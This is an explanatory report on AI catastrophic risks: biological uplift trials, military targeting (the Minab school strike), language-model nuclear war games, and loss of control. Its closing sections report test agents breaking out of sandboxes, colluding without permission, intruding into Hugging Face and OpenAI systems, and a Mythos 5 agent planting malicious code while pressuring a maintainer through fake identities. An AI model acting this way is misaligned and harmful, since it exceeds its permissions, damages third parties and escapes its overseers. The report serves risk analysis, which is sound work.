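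None of these tests required anyone to handle a living cell. The question writer has also done part of the work by describing the problem in the right terms and leaving out irrelevant details, whereas a beginner looking at a cloudy flask may not know which details to mention. The tests are also becoming less useful for measuring progress because models now get close to full marks on most of the public multiple-choice ones, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out.

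### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, an organisation in Massachusetts, that tested whether AI models help novices succeed at laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

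Four people with the models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The models helped most with growing cells. People with the models succeeded at this 69 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the others, and finished about six days sooner. On the hardest tasks, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the end, people who had used the models had a lower opinion of them than in the second week, while people who hadn't used them had become more sure that the models would have helped.

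Too few people finished for the main comparison to be informative. If access to the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore slightly hinder novices or help them substantially, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely. Users of the models also got further through the procedures, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

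The trial was easier in some ways than an attacker's work would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy anything suspicious, and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they also couldn't study at home and had only eight weeks, which made the work harder. Most importantly, nearly all the models dated from the first half of 2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do.

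### What developers found in their newest models

Anthropic and OpenAI each use two thresholds. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with little training make a known kind of weapon. Anthropic's upper threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. OpenAI's upper threshold is similar, but also covers models that could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between its two thresholds, and OpenAI did the same with Astra.

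Neither company has shown that its model can help a novice through every step of making a weapon. They apply the lower label as a precaution when tests can no longer rule this out. Astra exceeded OpenAI's guideline score on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, though OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful. Astra fell short on all four tests for the upper threshold, which measure skills such as predicting how a change to a protein will affect what it does.

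Anthropic relied more on people. Its biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved them time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None of them has rated any Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading specialist. They found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. The model tended to reassure users that practical obstacles would not matter, and changed its plans only when someone challenged it. Experts often did so, but people with less knowledge carried the errors forward. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent, reviewers rated the plans as only marginally feasible.

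These judgements are getting harder. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it concluded that the model did not cross the upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company has a commercial interest in staying below the threshold, and its panels are small. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outsiders, calls for larger tests with human participants and for independent assessment.

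### Hands-on skill, materials and testing

Sceptics accept that models contain a great deal of knowledge about virology, but deny that lack of knowledge was ever the main obstacle. An attacker still has to obtain controlled materials and equipment, repeat delicate work for months without contaminating it, and test whether the product works. Much of the skill is tacit, learned by doing the work and hard to put into words, and OpenAI itself considers it one of the main bottlenecks. Testing may be harder still, because biological designs that look good on a computer often fail in the laboratory, and no computer can confirm that a new agent would spread among people.

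The laboratory trial is the best evidence for this view. Half of the participants had access to AI models that outscored most virologists on written tests, yet 95 percent of that group failed to complete the core tasks.

Others reply that AI is reducing these obstacles too. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, describes agents that may increasingly coordinate several biological tools, plan experiments, run automated laboratory equipment and use the results to improve the next attempt. Manual skill matters less if a robot does the pipetting. SecureBio already tests whether models can write the code that operates such a robot, and GPT-5.6 Sol did well overall on the set of tests that includes this task. Better design tools can also reduce the number of candidates someone has to try.

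The trial supports the sceptics less strongly than its headline result suggests. Five beginners completed the core tasks using only the internet, working half-days for two months. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. The need for hands-on skill is clearly a serious barrier, but some people overcome it unaided, and an attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

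Most of the evidence for the reply comes from work on computers, however, and a person who can't do the laboratory work by hand would still need access to an automated laboratory, whose owner could ask what the experiment was for. On present evidence, AI probably helps trained biologists more than beginners. SecureBio's scientists found that Sol gave experts meaningful help with sensitive tasks, although the experts still had to supply judgement that it lacked. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with expert users, so it is unknown how much AI helps the people most able to cause a pandemic.

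An attacker also has to get the model to answer. SecureBio found that the best-protected models refused more than 90 percent of high-risk biological requests, while Sol, after its limited release, refused 66 percent. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that a handful of closed models had the strongest safeguards, and warns that these safeguards offer little practical security if anyone can download a capable open-weight model that answers freely.

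### Once an outbreak has begun

If prevention fails, the toll depends first on how soon somebody notices the outbreak. Doctors often recognise a new disease only after seeing several patients with an unexplained illness, and by then those patients have infected others. Laboratories can find it sooner if they routinely sequence the genetic material in samples from hospitals, travellers and sewage. AI could check far more of these sequences than people can, and might flag any that look engineered. If it raised many false alarms, officials would learn to ignore it.

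The next task is to slow the spread. Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks once it is below 1, so a response has to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections. That threshold is half if R is 2, three quarters if R is 4, and nine tenths if R is 10. Several measures can reach it together. If masks cut transmission by 30 percent and social distancing cuts the remainder by 40 percent, an R of 2 falls to 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the outbreak starts to shrink.

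Protective equipment is particularly useful against an engineered disease because it can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Nurses and power-station workers can use well-fitting respirators to filter the air they breathe from the first day. A vaccine or drug usually has to match the disease, and an attacker might choose or design an agent that existing ones don't stop.

AI may shorten the search for new drugs. OpenAI built a model for biology and drug discovery that is available only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a science hub in Shanghai in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). The hub designs molecules with AI, makes them, and tests them in cells and animals, so researchers can use the results of one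 round to improve the next without sending samples elsewhere.

Anthropic has also tested how useful AI is to defenders. It gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Each team included someone skilled at using language models, who worked with plant disease specialists in two teams and general microbiologists in the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This matters because there would never be enough specialists in a real emergency, but the teams produced only plans, not a working treatment.

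Faster design would not have saved much time in the last pandemic. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Western regulators first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine that December. Clinical trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. AI might help to choose doses, recruit volunteers or run factories, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill. In the example above, infections double every week, so other measures would have to hold the disease back for most of a year.

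Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* explains that scientists developing a live vaccine, for instance, have to grow the pathogen they want to stop. Anthropic's filters had been blocking legitimate biology along with dangerous requests, so the company rewrote them in August 2026 to let more legitimate work through. It gives vetted life scientists a less restricted version of its model, much as OpenAI does with its own biology model. But vetting takes time, and the first laboratory to see a new disease may be one that neither company has approved.

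## The view that military AI is the gravest danger

People who consider military AI the gravest danger point out that this danger doesn't depend on the rare person who wants to kill at random. Governments buy the weapons, train people to use them and order the attacks. Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets, and a mistake between nuclear-armed countries could kill more people in a day than any cyberattack.

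The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, it argues that these weapons are already in use, that their users often won't know whom the weapons will hit, or when and where, and that armed groups and criminals will get them too. In 2026, the ICRC and the UN secretary-general renewed a call for binding rules because the risks "have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

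Arms control researchers also worry that AI leaves people too little time to think. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports that companies are already building, testing or selling AI agents that combine battlefield data and help manage operations.

Military AI could kill many people by directing strikes at the wrong targets, guiding large numbers of cheap drones, drawing automated forces into a fight, or misleading leaders in a nuclear crisis. The evidence is strongest for mistaken strikes, which would probably kill the fewest people, and weakest for nuclear war, which would kill the most.

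### Wrong targets struck at scale

An air force can attack only as many targets as its staff can find, check and approve. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir makes for the Pentagon, raises that limit. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If checking doesn't speed up as much as planning, more errors will get through.

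AI could make each strike more accurate and still increase bystander deaths by allowing more strikes. Suppose an air force attacks 100 targets a day and gets 2 percent wrong, or two a day. With AI, it attacks 1,000 a day and gets 1 percent wrong, or 10 a day. If each mistake kills 10 people, the daily toll rises from 20 to 100, or 3,000 in a month. These figures are invented, but anything from dozens of deaths to several thousand seems plausible for a campaign lasting weeks.

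This argument is weakest in its comparison with human targeting. The New York Times obtained the US military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in its air war in the Middle East since 2014. They describe flawed intelligence, rushed targeting and thousands of civilian deaths, mostly without AI. To show that AI makes targeting worse, researchers would need error rates with and without it, and no armed force appears to have published them.

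The closest public figures cover a narrower skill, identifying objects. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts identified 84 percent. The system may have improved since then. An analyst can also correctly identify a building in a photograph without knowing who uses it now, which appears to have been the problem in Minab.

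### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports give up to about 175 deaths, and at least 120 of the dead were children. The toll was about three times California's threshold of 50 casualties but far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

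*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. Maven, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If ten officers had divided those targets among themselves over a 12-hour shift, they would have had about seven minutes to check each one. Some of the checking may have happened earlier, since officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that they had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war.

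Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. According to Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*, CNN reported that a military intelligence database still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school since at least 2016. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The Decoder relates a Los Angeles Times report that the military missed the analyst's note and that its computer systems didn't share information. Three people also told CNN that officials had ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the alerts appeared in the software they used to develop targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that, according to these sources, ignoring the warnings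 contributed directly to the strike.

The accounts disagree about AI's role in the strike. EconoTimes notes Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. According to the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that the causes included overreliance on AI, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Semafor's sources blamed people instead. Anyone who compared current satellite photographs with older ones would have seen new walls and a separate entrance. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

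These accounts are compatible if Maven drew on an outdated record and its users didn't check the record. The original mistake would then have been human, and the software would have helped the military act on it before anyone noticed.

The Pentagon has released very little. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said they had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans had approved the strikes, according to Particle News. The US opened a formal investigation in March (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026), and lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the nearly finished report would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest, according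 to the activist site Crust News (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Both companies have an interest in avoiding blame, and outsiders cannot check either statement until the Pentagon publishes its evidence.

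### Cheap drones as weapons of mass killing

A drone that finds its own target needs no pilot and no radio link for defenders to jam, so a small team could in principle launch hundreds at once. If attackers launched 10,000 drones, 20 percent got through and half of those killed one person each, 1,000 people would die. Killing 100,000 people at the same rate would take a million drones, because drones, unlike a contagious disease, don't multiply after the attack begins. One attack could therefore plausibly kill anywhere from a few people to several thousand, and only a government could easily reach the upper end.

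Drones could kill more people indirectly by destroying power stations or waterworks. The effects would resemble those of a cyberattack that damaged the same equipment.

The argument is weakest where it moves from individual drones to a coordinated massacre. Attackers would have to store, transport and launch thousands of drones without anyone stopping them, and nobody appears to have carried out a fully autonomous attack on that scale. Automatic targeting also remains unreliable. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that it catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. But poor accuracy would protect civilians less than soldiers, because people in a crowded square wear no camouflage and an attacker who wanted to kill at random would not care whom the drones hit. Investigators might also struggle to identify who had launched the drones.

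### Automated forces that escalate

Two armed forces that let software respond to attacks could end up in a battle that neither government ordered. Suppose one side's software mistakes a patrol for an attack and sends 10 drones, and each side then answers with 1.5 times as many as it faced. The tenth reply would involve about 577 drones. If the multiplier were below 1, the fighting would die down. At 0.8, for example, the tenth reply would be a single drone. If each reply took one minute, the ten replies would take ten minutes, which might be too short for officers to discover how the fighting had begun.

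Something similar happened in financial markets on May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, but nobody has the authority to impose a pause on two rival armies.

A brief clash might kill a few dozen people, while a full conventional war between major powers could kill hundreds of thousands. The argument is weakest in explaining how a clash would become a war. Software could start a skirmish, but leaders would have to decide to keep fighting for months, and there is no publicly known case of automated weapons starting a war. Commanders can also limit where and for how long a weapon operates. The danger is greatest if governments mistake each other's software errors for deliberate attacks, because their leaders may then choose to escalate.

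### AI in a nuclear crisis

AI could make nuclear war more likely by reporting an attack that isn't happening, or by giving leaders advice that makes a nuclear threat seem reasonable. False alarms happened before modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. A more accurate AI system would raise fewer false alarms, but officers who had learned to trust it might be less likely to doubt the ones it still raised.

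The possible death toll from using AI in nuclear forces is far larger than from any other military use of AI. The Hiroshima bomb had killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. An all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill tens of millions within hours, and many more could starve because of damage to harvests.

But nobody knows how much AI adds to the risk. Suppose a nuclear exchange would kill 50 million people. If AI added a one-in-10,000 chance of it over five years, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths, more than most drone attacks would cause. If AI added a one-in-a-million chance, the toll would be 50. Whether AI advice on nuclear weapons deserves more concern than mistaken air strikes therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Researchers have instead tried to find out what advice AI models would give.

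### War games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, which ran 150 simulations, 10 for each of five language models in each of three scenarios. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each led an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and none showed a significant tendency to de-escalate later. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later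 study found similar results in 12 newer models.

The most alarming recent result comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and attacks only 25 percent of the time.

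GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne also programmed occasional accidents that made an action more aggressive than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Two such accidents turned GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game.

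A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far more restraint. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, although the models threatened to do so in 8 to 22 percent. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which has developed military decision systems based on language models, but they oppose using such models to make nuclear decisions.

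The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counted whole games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the models and in the game. Payne's players could win or lose, some faced a deadline that made defeat final, and their instructions described one leader as willing to take risks.

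Smaller changes to a game also affect how often models escalate. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games with four models. In the basic version, 65 percent of games ended in war. When the models knew that the game would last exactly 10 rounds, every game did. When they could communicate, 42.5 percent did, which supports the old argument for hotlines between rival governments. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models. They took escalatory actions 10.7 percent of the time in the basic version and 28.6 percent of the time when the instructions emphasised coercion.

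Sceptics object that a simulated leader does not represent a real command system, in which a president has advisers, allies and several sources of information, and can wait or ask for more. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues required the models to pick one answer from a fixed list and had no human answers for comparison. When allowed to reject the list, the models did so on 19 percent of escalation questions, usually to combine options or attach conditions. These games therefore cannot show how likely a nuclear war is.

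They are better evidence that the advice is unreliable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. An adviser who asked only once could not see this variation. Companies have since released stronger models, which may give steadier advice, but an armed force would have to test its own system to find out.

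### Whether human control is enough

Governments usually reply that people will make the important decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

The American and Chinese presidents discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

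Such promises, if kept, rule out the worst case, in which a machine launches nuclear weapons by itself. They protect much less against bad advice. In Minab, a human approved the strike, according to the Pentagon, and the missiles still hit a school. Human control prevents mistakes only if the person has time to check, information that doesn't come from the same system, and permission to refuse. An officer who sees only an outdated database entry lacks the independent reason for doubt that Petrov had when he questioned the alarm. Outsiders would also struggle to verify a promise about advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no method exists for checking whether a model will recommend catastrophic escalation.

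Binding rules on autonomous weapons are some way off. On November 21, 2026, the 128 countries in the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years drafting an international instrument, which may turn out to have no legal force. They chose the word "elaborate" because some objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). More than 100 states had wanted a new law, and seven of them led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports. But every country had to consent, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to American and Russian opposition.

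The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to limit where, when and against what armies may use the rest. It cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before those weapons had spread. If the drafters finish on time and governments accept such rules, the rules could reduce the danger from drones and automated forces, though they are unlikely to do so before late 2028. They would not have covered the strike on Minab if, as the Pentagon says, a person approved it, and they would not cover an AI system that only advises a president.

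## The view that loss of control is the hardest to undo

Some AI safety researchers worry most about loss of control because the system that caused the damage might also interfere with the recovery. An AI system working against its operators could in principle adapt, hide, copy itself and return after engineers thought they had removed it, so nobody would know when it was safe to rebuild. By comparison, a missile does its harm once, a virus keeps spreading but can't hide until a vaccination campaign ends, and human hackers adapt but can be arrested and can't copy themselves.

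Someone can hold this view and still think loss of control is the least likely of the four dangers, because the argument is about how permanent the harm would be. The deaths in a pandemic are permanent too, but the survivors can still prepare for the next one. After a complete loss of control, people might no longer be able to prepare for future disasters.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition doesn't depend on the system's motives or on whether it is more intelligent than people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires "no clear path to regaining control", which leaves open whether a loss of control would count if recovery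 were possible but ruinously expensive. It also notes that people might give up control passively, or deliberately release AI systems that act on their own.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader, covering people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, point out that, read literally, this would include a coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions. They doubt the drafters meant to include such cases, since the company could easily stop the agent.

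*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies losses of control by whether regaining it would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". In the first case, people can still contain the system, remove it and rebuild, whereas in the second, no response would work and only earlier preparation could have helped. For example, keeping a manual shutdown for power stations that no hacker can disable might make it possible to regain control that would otherwise be lost for good. Even if control could not be regained, humanity would not necessarily go extinct and might live on indefinitely in a world it no longer ran.

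Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control without any system intending it. An accident might happen because nobody remembers how to run the waterworks without AI, or because agents react to one another too fast for people to intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports including accidents, arguing that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it.

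Responders have work to do in both cases. An accident usually stops when someone breaks the connection that feeds it, much as the pause in trading helped to end the market crash of May 2010. An adversary would look for a way around the break. Gruetzemacher also sorts the cases by how deeply the AI has become embedded in infrastructure:

| Type | Barely embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of simple self-copying agents on cloud services and household devices |
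| Adversarial, highly capable | A newly escaped system that still depends on computers people can identify | A power-seeking system that has prepared for attempts to contain it |
| Accidental, slow | Weak oversight, with a straightforward way back | Growing dependence over years, while people lose their skills |
| Accidental, fast | A chain reaction among agents, like a market crash | Unplanned coordination among agents across several kinds of infrastructure |

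The table shows why people who hold this view care so much about speed. A newly escaped system may be very capable, but for a short time its operators can still find the computers it runs on. Each agent in the swarm is unsophisticated, and the difficulty is having to find them all.

### Why a contained system might return

An escaped system would need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots to operate worldwide, according to Gruetzemacher, but could survive in one region with fewer of these. Governments could contain it by cutting off what it needs, but if they restored the networks before removing the system, they would have to contain it again. A capable system might have left dormant copies on ordinary devices. Gruetzemacher concedes that a copy scattered across such devices might run extremely slowly, but it could still learn from its first failure.

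Making sure that no hidden copies of the AI remain could cause a greater loss than the original damage. Suppose an attack causes a total outage that crews can repair steadily over 10 days. By the measure of lost function used earlier, the loss equals 5 days of full service. If crews must first spend 60 days searching for hidden copies, the loss rises to 65 days. Cutting power across a continent to contain the AI would also interrupt medical care and supplies of food and water.

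Nobody has tested any of this on a real escaped system. Gruetzemacher calls the framework preliminary and leaves out detection and verification, which would determine whether anyone acted in time and whether they could safely stop.

### Severity, persistence and a price in dollars

Stix and colleagues read 130 works to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 contained enough detail to estimate a cost. They plotted these 12 by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to prevent the AI system from doing more harm and to halt the harm it has already set off.

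They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall. Persistence doesn't include the work of standing the fallen dominoes up again, so it differs from recovery time. An attack that ruined a city's power stations in one minute would have low persistence even if the repairs took years.

Both axes use economic cost as a stand-in, on a logarithmic scale from 0 for $1 to 100 for $550 trillion:

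score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Events that cost less than about $1.4 billion are "Deviation", which Stix and colleagues don't count as loss of control. Human extinction is "Strict" loss of control, and everything in between is "Bounded". Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict. The scenarios didn't include enough information to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so they used the same cost for both axes of the graph, severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph can't distinguish a severe but brief disaster from a milder one that is very hard to stop.

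In one Bounded scenario, from Barnett and Gillen, an AI system takes over the data centre where its developer is training it and fakes its performance results. It escapes, copies itself to data centres around the world, and helps terrorist groups make biological weapons, which the groups release in many places at once, "throwing the world into chaos". Stix and colleagues took this to mean harm on the scale of COVID-19. They averaged two estimates of the pandemic's cost, $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion, to get $14.4 trillion, which scores 89.

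The range is narrow because two estimates of the cost of COVID-19 are close, and it doesn't measure how uncertain the scenario is. The comparison may also understate the scenario's cost, because nobody chose the COVID-19 virus for its effects or kept releasing new ones. If the AI system stayed hidden and helped repeat the attack every five years, four attacks at the same cost would total $57.6 trillion. The estimate also leaves out the cost of hunting down a hostile AI system, the feature that is supposed to distinguish loss of control from other catastrophes. On the other hand, simultaneous outbreaks would attract attention quickly, and weapons that failed or weren't contagious would do far less damage than COVID-19 did.

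Other estimates are admittedly rough. Stix and colleagues considered a scenario in which security software locks out its administrators and severely slows American hospitals and ports. They estimated the damage by scaling up the losses from two hurricanes, which gave $1.28 trillion for one and $25.4 trillion for the other.

The weakness of measuring harm in money is clearest for extinction. Stix and colleagues price it at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate based on a value of $50,000 per life. That is about 38 times the cost of COVID-19, and few people would accept that 38 such pandemics would be as bad as the end of humanity. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that money may be an imperfect measure. It is reasonable for comparing losses that people can repair or replace, but the argument for putting loss of control first depends on irreversible losses.

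### The break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In 2025, Stix and colleagues judged that no real event had been serious enough to count as loss of control. Two incidents in July 2026 resembled loss of control more closely than earlier events had, but did no more damage. Both happened during tests of hacking ability in which the testers had switched off some normal safeguards.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve hacking exercises in isolation. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents reached the internet, cooperated without permission and broke into outside systems to look for answers, though no human had directed them to attack anyone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200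 agents were involved between July 7 and July 13.

On July 11 the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and spread through several groups of its servers over the weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. According to OpenAI, agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

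Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model.

The clean-up gives some support to the worry about verification. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The agents had scattered code from their hacking exercise across the servers. Staff struggled to tell it from code that could give an intruder lasting access, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about. A country could not easily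 rebuild a third of its computers the way a company can rebuild its own servers in a few weeks.

Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. By July 19 they had full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, and the next day the company connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI isolated the research model's parameters and paused part of its training programme. It reported no effect on customer data or products. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

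### The malicious code in AISI's test

AISI's incident began a few days later. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models to solve a hacking challenge, with internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

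In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Someone else who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. The activity started on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28. Within about an hour of the alert, staff ended every test and isolated the machines.

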